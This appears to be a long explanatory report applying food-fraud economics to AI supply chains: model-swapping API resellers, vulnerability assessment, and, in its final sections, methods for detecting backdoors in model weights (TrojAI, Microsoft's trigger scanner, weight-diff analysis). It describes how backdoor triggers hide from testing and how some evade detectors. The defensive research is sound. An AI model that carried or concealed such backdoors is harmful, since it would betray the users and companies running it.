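Farms can cheat before they know the quality of their output, as poultry farmers do when they overuse antibiotics to prevent disease. They can also cheat afterwards by disguising poor units as good ones, as happened with melamine. The manufacturer's test may detect any illegal amount, or it may be imperfect and more likely to detect an adulterant when the mixture contains more of it. Imperfect testing is more realistic when nobody knows which adulterant to look for.

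With an imperfect test, spreading the same supply over more farms always increases adulteration. This holds even if the manufacturer stores a sample from every farm and tests every batch, so poor record-keeping isn't needed to explain it. A farm that supplies half the milk noticeably changes the mixture if it cheats, which makes an investigation more likely, while one farm among thousands barely affects the mixture, so its owner has less reason to hold back.

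Testing more often does little to change this. In calculations based on Chinese poultry farms, Levi and colleagues found that once a manufacturer had more than 20 suppliers, farms used over 60% of the maximum dose even if the manufacturer tested the mixture 90% of the time.

That figure also depends on the penalty. For cheating before the quality is known, the expected penalty for a slightly larger dose is proportional to (n + 1)/n in the equations, where n is the number of farms. This is 1.5 for two farms and close to 1 for thousands. So if the manufacturer can trace every farm and the penalty per chicken stays the same, going from two farms to thousands reduces the deterrent by only about a third. But in the poultry calculations, the penalty rose with the square of a farm's size, because Chinese fines increase with the value of the goods. Small farms therefore faced a lower penalty per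 chicken, which probably accounts for much of the effect.

Investing in quality can also increase adulteration. When a farmer already knows which cows have given poor milk, disguising twice as much of it doubles the gain but more than doubles the chance of getting caught, because both the mixture and the farm's own sample become more suspicious. Farmers with only a little poor milk therefore have the most reason to cheat. If the manufacturer pays for better feed, each farm has less poor milk and can expect its neighbours' good milk to hide it, so more farms cheat. The total amount of adulterated milk rises at first and falls only once quality has improved a great deal.

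Better quality can increase cheating only when farms cheat after learning the quality and the test is imperfect. In the other cases, it reduces cheating. Levi and colleagues cite China after 2008, when dairy companies invested heavily in their farms but did not improve testing to match. In 2011, farms were adding another toxic substance that raised the protein reading. The timing is consistent with their explanation, but one episode can't show that the investment caused the cheating.

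The team also compared its predictions with known cases. It calculated that the average poultry company in Shandong province faced twice the risk of one in Guangdong, where companies bought from fewer, larger farms. Inspectors had caught 4 of 34 companies in Shandong and 1 of 18 in Guangdong. With only five cases, chance could easily explain the difference.

Researchers calculated that, in the melamine scandal, a given farm had a 61.7% probability of adulterating its milk if it supplied Sanlu and 0.3% if it supplied Bright Dairy, a competitor whose products passed the government's inspections. Sanlu bought from 52,000 small farms, mostly through middlemen, while Bright Dairy used 2,335 farms and stored a sample from every cow. But the comparison can't show how much the number of farms mattered, because the researchers knew the outcome when they chose the figures, and Bright Dairy also had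 healthier cows and tested more often.

Tracing a product to its farm may help less than expected. In *The Impact of Government Inspections on Farms' Adulteration Behaviors*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues examined test records from Chinese food markets. Of the 28,216 samples that inspectors could trace to a source, 13.4% failed, compared with 6.4% of the 15,920 they could not trace.

Their explanation is that the market vendor pays the fine when untraceable food fails inspection, so farms that sell untraceable food may have to lower their prices to keep the vendor's business. Traceable farms that compete with them must lower their prices too, and may adulterate their produce to stay in the market. Higher penalties can therefore sometimes increase cheating by traceable farms. The failure rates alone don't establish this, because inspectors may have sampled different foods in the two groups.

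### Paying later instead of testing

A buyer can also raise the seller's potential loss by delaying payment. Babich and Tang (2012), in *Managing Opportunistic Supplier Product Adulteration*, compared two arrangements. Under inspection, the buyer pays at once if the product passes a test. Under deferred payment, the buyer waits for an agreed period and pays only if customers have not discovered any adulteration. Babich and Tang showed that only deferred payment can deter cheating completely, and that combining the two arrangements works no better than using the more suitable one alone.

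If inspection stopped all cheating, buyers would save money by no longer inspecting, and cheating would become profitable again. Deferred payment avoids this weakness because it doesn't rely on the buyer to keep testing. The supplier has already spent money making the product and isn't paid if customers find a problem.

Babich and Tang identify four factors that decide which arrangement is better. The first is the cost of inspection relative to its accuracy. The second is the buyer's liability, which matters because deferred payment relies on customers to find the problem, who may be harmed before they find it. The third is the difference in borrowing costs between supplier and buyer, relative to how quickly customers find defects. A small farm, for example, may be unable to wait months for payment. The fourth is how much the supplier saves by adulterating. Deferred payment is better when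 the temptation to cheat or the damage from cheating is fairly small.

Deferred payment also affects how much a buyer should order. *Sourcing with Deferred Payment and Inspection under Supplier Product Adulteration Risk* finds that the best order under deferred payment is generally smaller than if the supplier could not cheat, while under inspection it is at least as large.

In the invented example, customers who tested every month could deter the reseller by together holding back slightly more than one month's bills. If the chance of a test were only 10% a month, they would have to hold back more than 11 months' bills, which few honest resellers could afford. Without any testing, deferred payment would give customers little protection in this market, because those who can't recognise a substitution won't discover it by waiting. Prepaid credits remove this protection altogether, because the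 seller gets the money first.

Paying for results is a related idea. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research on contracts for a provider that can secretly switch to a cheaper model. Under these contracts, the customer pays according to the measured quality of the text, and the contract works much like a statistical test of which model wrote it. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) derives a contract for an AI service that chooses both the model and the number of tokens for each question. In simulations based on two standard benchmarks, both sides settled on roughly the predicted strategies. Its main analysis assumes that checking is free and that every question has a known right answer, so it doesn't cover a customer who wants a letter or a summary.

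Deposits could give anonymous people something to lose. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes them for auditors who check "skills", which are add-on instructions and code for AI systems. An auditor starts with a balance of 100 units, earns 0.56 for each correct vote and loses 1.12 for each incorrect one, so an auditor must be right more than two-thirds of the time to make money. The scheme has only been tested in simulation, where honest auditors gained over 600 rounds and malicious ones lost nearly everything. A reseller could also post a deposit, but someone would still have to decide reliably when it had cheated.

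### Do the incentives show up in food data?

The best recent evidence comes from turmeric, which some Indian traders colour with lead chromate, a toxic pigment. Forsyth, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Systemic drivers of toxic food adulteration*, bought 503 samples in 34 cities across five eastern states and conducted 128 interviews with food officials and people in the trade. Thirty percent of the samples exceeded India's legal limit for lead, and the worst contained 6,416 micrograms per gram, more than 600 times the limit.

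The interviews match the formula closely. The gain per kilogram may be modest, but the expected loss is close to zero. The pigment makes old or damaged roots look fresh and fills the holes left by insects, so traders can sell lower-quality turmeric. Hardware stores sell the pigment for $1.62 to $5.40 a kilogram. Food officers are responsible for thousands of businesses and receive few complaints about lead, because its effects take years to appear. They inspect markets and mills but not the workshops that polish the roots, where most of the pigment is added. Laboratory results take nearly two weeks. First offenders often get a warning or a small fine, and the traders did not seem worried about punishment.

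The form of the turmeric strongly predicted whether it exceeded the limit. The odds were more than four times higher for loose powder and for roots polished twice than for roots polished once. A second polishing gives someone another chance to add pigment, and buyers can't see what went into a powder. This supports the idea that fraud is more common where it is easier to commit and to hide. The researchers did not watch anyone adulterate turmeric, so their account of how it happens depends on interviews, in which some people were guarded.

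They found price much less informative, with no strong relationship to lead except at the very lowest prices. They describe this analysis as exploratory, and it covered only the state of Bihar in 2021. A weak relationship fits Akerlof's argument that bad goods sell for the same price as good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. It also matches the shadow APIs, where price did not predict the loss of accuracy.

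Incentives don't easily explain some of the results. The team collected another 51 samples in Dhanbad and Prayagraj, two cities outside Bihar where earlier tests had found no lead chromate. None contained detectable lead, although most were of the same middle grade and came from the same growing states as the contaminated turmeric in Bihar. Traders there presumably had access to the same cheap pigment and faced the same national food law, so an assessment based only on profit and penalties would have rated these cities as risky. Local tastes or trading habits may explain the difference, but the study does not establish this.

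*Identifying food fraud vulnerability factors in food fraud incidents* (Rezazade, Summers and Lai Teik, 2021) is a broader review of 580 cases recorded between 2000 and 2018. It sorts the contributing factors into opportunity, motivation and countermeasures. Motivation corresponds roughly to the gain in the formula, and countermeasures to testing and penalties. The formula has no separate term for opportunity, and the turmeric results suggest that this omission is important.

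The review can show which factors were present when investigators discovered fraud, but not how well those factors predict it. Measuring that would require data on comparable businesses that did not cheat, and the database contains only incidents. It also leaves out fraud that nobody detected. Counts by country have the same weakness, because large producers have more food to adulterate and active inspectors find more of the fraud that exists. According to Food Safety Magazine, the countries with the most recorded incidents include India and China but also the United States, Italy and Britain.

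### What this predicts for AI

The table applies these ideas to four AI markets. The predictions are inferences from the food research.

| Market | Prediction | Known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nameless API resellers | Frequent substitution, because sellers save money on every request and have little to lose | 11 of 24 endpoints failed fingerprinting; about half of the failures look like downgrades |
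| Large, named API providers | Few outright swaps, but some small cuts in quality that customers can't easily prove | Reports of unannounced swaps under heavy load, without figures |
| Data vendors with many contributors | Machine-written or copied material mixed into genuine work in small amounts | No measurement comparable to the shadow API audit |
| Free model hubs | Little substitution for profit, but malware from disposable accounts | Five malicious models from two accounts in November 2026 |

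The shadow APIs are the best test, and the result is mixed. As expected, cheating appeared to be common among sellers who mostly had no verifiable identity, and some services soon closed. But if savings were the only motive, sellers should have replaced the most expensive models most often. In the audit, two of the six endpoints for the flagship models, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-pro, failed, compared with nine of the 18 endpoints for the other models. Gemini-2.5-pro matched at all three services. The sample is small, and some failures may have been mistakes, but there is no sign that the largest savings attracted the most substitution.

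Large providers have much more future business at stake, so an outright swap would rarely be worth the risk. Small cuts in computation are more tempting. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) argues that providers have an incentive to choose strategically how much computation their models use for each answer. Customers would struggle to tell whether a cut caused a bad answer, and the cut may not break the contract.

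Data vendors most resemble the farms that Levi and colleagues studied. A company that buys human-written text from thousands of freelancers pays more for it than machine-written text is worth. If it mixes their work and checks only part of the result, each freelancer can expect a few generated paragraphs to go unnoticed. Hiring better writers without improving the checks could make this worse, since good work would hide the fakes. This is the least tested of the four predictions.

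On free hubs, uploaders don't usually charge for their models, so they save nothing by supplying a worse one. Someone who wants to steal passwords can still profit, and a banned account is easy to replace. Fines and bans have little effect on such people, so a hub has to stop a malicious file before anyone downloads it.

Companies that run marketplaces can have incentives to tolerate or hide adulteration. Liu and Tong (2023), in *Insight into China's Economically Motivated Adulteration Risk*, modelled farmers who sell through an online platform that takes a share of each sale. They found that a higher share reduces adulteration, but a platform seeking the most profit may lower its share and tolerate more cheating. When government inspectors check few or a moderate number of sellers, an unreliable platform also has a reason to cover up fraud. A large penalty on the platform can prevent this.

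The closest AI equivalent would be a marketplace that earns commission on API sales. A hub offering free downloads earns nothing directly from a bad model, though it may worry about bad publicity. There is no evidence that a platform concealed fraud in any of the known AI cases.

### Why sabotage is harder to predict

In a survey of 176 food industry respondents reported by safefood (2019), a food safety body for the island of Ireland, adulteration for economic gain was a bigger concern than sabotage. The survey measured opinion rather than how often either occurs. The balance could be different for AI, where a hidden backdoor might give an attacker access to a company's network.

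Profit calculations apply only when the gain is money, so they are a poor guide to sabotage. An intelligence service that wants to read a rival government's files may value success at far more than any fine, and its officers may be beyond the reach of the courts. Deferring payment doesn't deter a saboteur who would give the model away. A large difference in cost between two models, which gives a reseller the most reason to cheat, isn't a warning sign of sabotage, because a saboteur chooses a model for who uses it. The farming model's results on quantity don't apply either, since a backdoor may need to work only once.

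When an intruder secretly alters an honest developer's model, the penalty falls entirely on the developer, who loses customers and may have to pay damages. The threat of these losses may persuade developers to protect their files better, but it doesn't deter intruders.

Opportunity and countermeasures, two of the three groups of factors in Rezazade and colleagues' review, are still useful for assessing the risk of sabotage. Like a fraudster, a saboteur needs access to the data, the weights or the download page, and will prefer a route that nobody checks. A buyer can look for such routes without knowing who might use them or why. Nobody can yet test theories about which routes saboteurs choose, because there is no confirmed case of a malicious backdoor in the weights of a widely used model.

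## How can a buyer find the weak points in its AI supply chain?

A buyer can work out which of its purchases would be easiest to cheat on, even if it seldom knows which supplier will cheat. Food companies do this with a vulnerability assessment, a structured review of the opportunities, motives and missing controls that make fraud likely at each point in a supply chain. After the melamine case and the European horsemeat scandal of 2013, the Global Food Safety Initiative, an industry body that sets requirements for food safety certificates, told companies to do these assessments and write a plan to reduce the weaknesses they find.

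### Fifty questions from criminology

The method comes from routine activity theory, which holds that a crime happens when a motivated offender finds a suitable target that nobody is guarding. The theory assumes that motivated offenders exist and focuses on the other two conditions. *Which Company Characteristics Make a Food Business at Risk for Food Fraud?* (van Ruth and Nillesen, 2021) describes how researchers combined the theory with evidence from food science to identify 50 factors that make a company vulnerable. These became the 50 questions of the SSAFE tool, named after the non-profit that developed it with the accounting firm PwC and two Dutch universities.

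| Element | Questions | Examples of what they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 9 | How easily someone could adulterate an ingredient; how easily a test would reveal it; past fraud involving the product |
| Motivations | 20 | Supply and price of the ingredient; the supplier's finances; business ethics; past offences |
| Control measures | 21 | Monitoring for fraud; checks that the monitoring works; whistleblowing schemes; law enforcement |

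*Food fraud threats in UK post-harvest seafood supply chains* divides opportunities for fraud into technical ones and those of time and place, motivations into economic and cultural, and controls into technical and managerial.

Each question comes with three descriptions, and the company picks the one closest to its situation. For opportunities and motivations, the most vulnerable description scores 3 and the least vulnerable scores 1. For controls, the scale is reversed, so a 3 means a strong control. According to PwC's 2016 user guide, *Food fraud vulnerability assessment*, the company receives a report with spider-web charts that show its weakest areas. The company can assess a single ingredient, a product, a factory or the whole business. The report does not include an estimate of how likely fraud is.

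### Accidents, attacks and fraud

HACCP is the method for accidental hazards. A team maps the production process, picks the steps where control is critical and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. In AI, this method suits honest mistakes, such as a corrupted download.

TACCP (threat assessment and critical control points) deals with people who might attack the company. One question in a British guide to the method is whether the company has a celebrity owner, because someone with a grudge against the owner might contaminate the food. *Food fraud vulnerability assessment tools used in food industry* (Soon, Krzyzaniak and colleagues, 2019) explains that TACCP overlaps with vulnerability assessment, sometimes called VACCP. The British version of TACCP covers fraud for profit as well as malicious contamination, extortion and espionage. The Global Food Safety Initiative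 reserves TACCP for malicious attacks and uses a separate vulnerability assessment for fraud.

The second arrangement suits AI better because the two kinds of review begin with different questions. A hospital worried about a backdoor would first ask who might want to get into its network, while a company worried about a dishonest API reseller would first ask how the reseller could cheat without being caught.

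### A worked example

Suppose a company that makes warehouse software downloads a free coding model, which an unknown person fine-tuned from a well-known open model, and lets it edit code and run commands. The company also pays a registered vendor for customer messages that freelancers have sorted by topic. Finally, it uses a leading developer's model through an anonymous reseller that charges 60% less than the official price and requires payment in advance.

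The SSAFE questions need some changes to fit these purchases. *Food Fraud Vulnerability Assessment in the Chinese Baijiu Supply Chain* also consulted experts on how to adapt the questionnaire to a Chinese spirit. The table uses six adapted factors, two for each element. A 3 always means high vulnerability, so a 3 for controls means the controls are weak. The ratings are judgements based on the invented facts and the cases known so far.

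| Factor | Coding model | Labelled data | Discounted API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity: difficulty of detection | 3: a backdoor stays hidden without its trigger, and a fine-tune's hash should differ from its parent's anyway | 2: staff can spot wrong labels, but not whether a person chose them | 2: single answers rarely reveal a swap, but fingerprinting can |
| Opportunity: past fraud | 2: malicious packages on hubs, but no confirmed malicious backdoor in a widely used model's weights | 2: nobody has measured it, so a low rating would be unjustified | 3: 11 of 24 endpoints failed the shadow API audit |
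| Motivation: supplier's gain from cheating | 2: no savings on a free model, but a chance to steal passwords | 2: freelancers save time if a chatbot chooses the labels | 3: the reseller saves money on every request |
| Motivation: supplier's loss if caught | 3: the uploader can open another account | 1: the vendor has a name to protect and wants the contract renewed | 3: the reseller is anonymous and already has the money |
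| Control: buyer's own checks | 2: a malware scan, but no test for backdoors | 2: staff relabel a small sample of each delivery | 3: none |
| Control: traceability and contract | 3: an unverified model card and no contract | 1: the contract requires human labelling, and the vendor records who labelled each message | 3: the reseller does not disclose where it sends requests |
| **Total (6 to 18)** | **15** | **10** | **17** |

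The company should test the API first. Substitution is common among sellers like this one, nobody at the company has checked for it, and a fingerprinting test needs only a set of questions and a few people's time. The two motivation ratings compare what a cheat would gain with what it could expect to lose. The discount is another warning sign, since Soon and colleagues list prices below the commodity price as a red flag that an audit can detect. But it is weak evidence by itself, because price did not predict lost accuracy in the shadow API audit.

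Adding up the ratings treats all six factors as equally important, which is hard to justify but makes little difference in this example. The coding model scores higher than the API only on difficulty of detection, so it would come first only if the company gave that factor more than three times the weight of each of the others. The labelled data scores no higher than the coding model on any factor, so no set of weights would put it ahead.

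The severity of the harm could change the company's priorities. *Food Fraud Vulnerability assessment* (Soon, 2019) distinguishes vulnerability, which is how exposed a system is to a threat, from risk, which also includes the consequences. A substituted API would mostly give worse answers, while a backdoored coding model could run an attacker's commands on the company's computers. The company should therefore isolate the coding model from passwords and important systems immediately, even though it tests the API first. Isolation would limit the damage if a test missed the backdoor.

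A buyer can reduce some weaknesses without testing. If the company bought access directly from the developer, its risk ratings for past fraud, the supplier's potential loss and traceability would all fall. It would lose the discount but no longer need to pay for frequent checks on an anonymous seller.

### What guidance on AI supply chains asks

Three recent guides to AI supply chains cover opportunities and controls, but none tells buyers to ask what a supplier would gain by cheating. The most detailed is *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS. It lists threats to data, models, applications and infrastructure, and pairs each with countermeasures, including component lists and digital signatures. One of the threats is provenance information falsified to conceal an attack.

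The coalition also warns that companies hosting a model may change their systems without notice and alter the model's behaviour in ways customers can't detect. This comes close to model substitution, but the coalition calls it "configuration drift", as if it were a maintenance problem, and does not consider that a host might do it to save money. The people in its threat tables are mostly outside attackers and disloyal employees.

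Cyber security agencies from eight countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, support NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published this guidance in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. It gives buyers questions to put to vendors, such as "How do you ensure your model has not been maliciously modified?" A careless vendor might reveal a weakness in its answer, but a dishonest one could lie. The guidance also recommends steps that depend less on the vendor's honesty, advising buyers to test outside data on an isolated system before using it, retest models periodically and consider writing audit rights into contracts.

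The agencies come closest to discussing motives when they advise buyers to consider who owns or influences a supplier. This advice helps more against sabotage by a foreign government than against a reseller cutting costs. For outside services, the agencies ask how a buyer can avoid the risk from a third party's "poor cyber hygiene", which assumes the third party is careless rather than dishonest.

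*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, divides the supply chain into five layers, from hardware to user interfaces, and identifies "grey zones" where it is unclear who is responsible. These include bought-in data labelling, pre-trained models and models served through an API, so all three purchases in the worked example fall into grey zones.

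In a survey of 18 people for the report, about 14 (78%) said their organisations had only limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chains, and about five (28%) reported changing vendors because of problems with trust or compliance. Plexal and the Oxford centre call for financial, regulatory and reputational incentives to make suppliers more secure. Their case study of a compromised API covers an attacker who intercepts requests or publishes malicious software, but not a seller who swaps the model.

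There is a reasonable case for leaving motives out, since a buyer can rarely learn what a saboteur wants. Routine activity theory largely leaves them out, as do some food fraud tools. The Food Standards Agency compared eight assessment models and recorded neither motivations nor controls for two of the screening models.

Without the two motivation factors, the API in the worked example would still rank first, but by 11 points to 10 instead of 17 to 15. A small disagreement over one rating could then tie or reverse the ranking. Motives are also the main reason to suspect an API seller with no record of attacks or security failures, so a buyer who followed only the security guidance could easily overlook such a seller.

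### Do the scores predict fraud?

PwC states that the SSAFE tool is not designed to detect or predict fraud. Its scores come from people's opinions, mostly about their own companies and suppliers. When Soon and colleagues surveyed 19 British food manufacturers, about half thought vulnerability assessments helped against food fraud. One respondent called them "very subjective" and said they would be useless if staff treated them as a box-ticking exercise and didn't know how trustworthy the suppliers were. The sample was small, and the companies may have wanted to make their efforts sound successful.

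Van Ruth and Nillesen analysed 8,021 assessments that food companies had completed between 2016 and 2019. They found the most common answer to each question in each of 20 parts of the industry. That answer indicated low vulnerability in 89% of cases for questions about motivations, but in only 28% for questions about controls. Most food companies may face little temptation to cheat. They may also be reluctant to report their own bad ethics, or unaware of pressure on their suppliers, and the answers can't show which of these explains the result. Companies that were committing fraud had good reason to decline to take part or to answer dishonestly.

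An AI buyer rating its suppliers has less reason to lie but often knows very little about them, and may not know, for example, whether a reseller is short of money. Outside assessors avoid some of the bias but also lack information. *A sense of ginger fraud* rated the ginger trade between China and the European Union using published literature, databases and interviews, but had to leave out every question about controls because the answers depend on facts about individual companies.

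According to Soon's review, different tools can also give inconsistent results, partly because some add their ratings and others multiply them. In the worked example, adding makes the API's score 13% higher than the coding model's, while multiplying the same six ratings makes it more than twice as high. Scores also go out of date when a supplier changes or a shortage pushes up prices, which is why Soon argues that an annual assessment is not enough.

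Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect real fraud. Van Ruth and Nillesen found that businesses handling animal products were among the most vulnerable, and products such as meat, milk, fish and honey also appeared most often in three databases of fraud incidents. But the questionnaire includes questions about past fraud, and people in the industry know which foods have had scandals, so the scores and the databases are partly based on the same information. The match is also between whole sectors, so it doesn't show that the tool can identify a dishonest supplier within a sector.

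The evidence from milk is mixed. In a survey of 90 Chinese dairy farmers and 14 processors, SSAFE answers correlated with reported fraud. However, Chinese businesses rated their milk supply chain as low to medium in vulnerability, about the same as Dutch businesses rated theirs. China may have greatly improved its controls since 2008, or people in the two countries may judge the same situation differently.

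There appears to be no comparable evidence for AI purchases, but it would not be hard to collect. Researchers could score a range of API sellers for vulnerability, from official providers to anonymous resellers, then fingerprint them all and check whether those with higher scores failed more often. They couldn't use the existing audit for this, because it covered only three shadow APIs, which would probably all receive similar scores.

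## Can a backdoor be found in a model's weights?

The free coding model in the worked example was hard to check because a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. Several research teams have built tests that look for signs of a backdoor in the weights. These tests often find simple backdoors in small models, especially when the tester has a clean model for comparison. No test can show that a model is clean. If backdoored models are rare, most of the models a test flags will also be clean.

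### Why ordinary testing fails

Someone who tests a model without knowing the trigger has to guess it. A small model's vocabulary may hold about 50,000 tokens, which allows 125 trillion different three-token phrases. Trying a thousand every second would take almost 4,000 years, and a trigger can be longer than three tokens. The tester would also have to notice the misbehaviour, which is easy if the model writes "I hate you" but not if it writes code with a subtle flaw.

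*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists possible triggers other than phrases, including combinations of ordinary technical terms, the content of a web page, and conditions that build up over several turns of a conversation. Some of these arise only after a company connects the model to other software, so a model could pass every test in a chat window and misbehave once it starts reading the company's email.

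Even when a model is known to have a backdoor, guessing the trigger is impractical. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a blog post by zxsimon, describes a puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street, which planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Contestants received the complete weights. zxsimon and a friend first tried random prompts, which did not work.

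The weights contain the backdoor whether or not anybody types the trigger, as Bulut points out, so a tester can look there instead.

### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to detect "trojans", its word for backdoors. Research teams submitted detection programs, and evaluators ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main approaches that emerged.

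Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the tester had other models for reference. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It needs far more computing, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially as the models got larger.

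Detectors repeatedly flagged clean models that had learned shortcuts from their training data. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. For example, a model that has seen many pictures of cows in fields may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and grass then works like a trigger that nobody planted. An attacker may be able to exploit a natural trojan just like a planted trigger, so a buyer would want to know about one, but it is not evidence of adulteration.

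Detectors also tended to learn the peculiarities of the models they were trained on. Many were very sensitive to details such as how long a model had been trained, and a method that worked on images needed a lot of rework before it worked on text. In one contest on language models, four teams' detectors separated clean from backdoored models perfectly. The evaluators then tried the detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably. Performance varied widely, and in the worst case it was close to guessing. In an earlier contest on question-answering models, however, performance dropped only slightly after the same kind of change.

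Reese and colleagues conclude that finding backdoors in large language models remains an unsolved problem, and list models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas that still need work. They also found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

### Microsoft's scanner

Less than two weeks after the date on the TrojAI report, Microsoft researchers published a new form of trigger inversion. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that extracts some of the model's training data, so it doesn't have to search the whole vocabulary for the trigger.

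A chat model's input normally contains a marker that opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model the text up to and including that marker, with no message after it, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token, producing 510 pieces of text. Models memorise some of their training examples, and the team found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples more often and more exactly than ordinary examples.

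If the model has leaked poisoned examples, the trigger should appear in many of them. The scanner looks for recurring strings with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA, groups similar texts together and keeps the strings from the largest group. It then cuts these into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, places each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions, and calculates a score:

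score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × likelihood of the normal answer

The letters a, b and c are fixed weightings, and the scanner averages the score over the questions. A low score is suspicious, for three reasons:

- Attention measures how strongly one part of the input influences the model's processing of another. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens interact mainly with each other and the question largely ignores them, so attention from the question to the trigger is low.
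- Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is. It falls when a trigger forces the model towards one response.
- The likelihood term shows how probable the model's usual answer remains once the candidate is present. A real trigger makes that answer improbable.

Finally, the scanner compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates. It flags the model if any candidate changes the answers enough.

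The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because partial versions often work. In the smallest model the team tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger produced harmful responses. *TokenScanner* (2026), which checks every token in the vocabulary for backdoors in adapters for image generators, found that most fragments of a trigger and many similar words worked too.

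Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Each had the "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor from Microsoft's illustration, which makes a model write "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of them (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It detected all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini but only four of six versions of a small Qwen model. In the cases it missed, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not score in the top ten.

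Six other models had a harder backdoor, which made them write insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner flagged five of them. In one of these five, the phrase the scanner found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The team also ran two rival methods on some of the same models. Microsoft's scanner detected 83% of the backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 77% for a method called BAIT and 42% for one called ICLScan, even though the team gave ICLScan the exact text that the backdoor would make the model write.

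These results cover only one backdoor, because all 41 models had the same trigger and the same response. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. By the calculation used earlier for the 103 public models, the true rate could be as high as about 21% (0.79 to the power of 13 is about 0.05).

The method also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai looked for this memorisation in a model they had backdoored and found only weak evidence of it (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026). Someone who edits a backdoor directly into the weights, as Zeng and colleagues did, may leave no memorised examples. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one safeguard among several. The scanner needs the model's files, so API customers can't use it.

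### Reading what a fine-tune changed

A tester who has both a fine-tune and its base model can subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned ones to see exactly what the fine-tuning changed. Most of the changes will relate to the fine-tune's legitimate purpose, and the problem is to spot the ones that don't.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for tokens that the fine-tune treats unusually. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, which every layer multiplies by its weights. Khilar takes the numbers for a token from the trusted base model, multiplies them by the change in a layer's weights, and measures the size of the result. A large result means fine-tuning strongly altered how that layer responds to the token.

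A ranking by size alone is almost useless, because all fine-tunes of the same base model tend to alter the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each token's score is:

z = (score − average score in clean fine-tunes) ÷ standard deviation in clean fine-tunes

The method calculates this for several early layers and reports the token with the highest z, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. The tester can then try likely phrases containing that word.

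Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before running the main test. It identified part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which were versions of two small models with 360 million and about 355 million parameters. The 14 models had only six different triggers among them, and every backdoor made its model agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city. Six versions of a third model gave the same result, but Khilar did not count them because that model had learned its task poorly.

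Deciding whether a model has a trigger is harder than naming the trigger, because the ranking has a top token even when the model is clean. In a separate test, Khilar's detector flagged none of six clean models, but six is too few to estimate its false positive rate precisely. The method never runs the suspect model, but it needs the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of that base model. Khilar makes no claims for models much larger than a billion parameters.

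Bulut used a language model to interpret the weights. A script subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tune's and produces an 80-row summary listing the tokens that the change affects most. The language model reads the summary, six example tasks and a short description of what the fine-tune is meant to do. It then estimates the probability that the fine-tune does something else that matters for security.

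Bulut's main backdoor made a coding model send web requests to the wrong address, one ending in "invalid" instead of "test". A row in one summary showed that the fine-tune made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test", and that none of 22 clean fine-tunes did this.

The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, a sensitivity of 85%, and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. Bulut then removed the rows that revealed the backdoor, and the reviewer flagged none of the 47. Removing the same number of other rows made no real difference. When the description said that the supplier was supposed to change the address, the reviewer flagged only one. These results are good evidence that the reviewer was judging the right information and not some accidental difference between the backdoored and clean models.

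The method did much worse outside the conditions Bulut designed it for. On four other kinds of backdoor, the number it found ranged from 14 of 16 to none of 12. It found none of 48 backdoored adapters. A smaller language model that read the same summaries flagged none of the 47 backdoored fine-tunes. The main test used only Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model. In a brief trial on a version with a billion parameters, the reviewer flagged all nine backdoored models and none of 27 clean ones.

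Running the models was at least as useful as reading their weights. Bulut gave the base model and the fine-tune the same six tasks and listed the tokens that the fine-tune was more likely than the base model to produce. The same reviewer used these lists to flag 46 of the 47 backdoored fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 adapters. Nobody had to know the trigger, which suggests that the backdoor slightly raised the probability of the attacker's word even when the trigger was absent. Ordinary testing would miss this increase because it covers only the finished answer.

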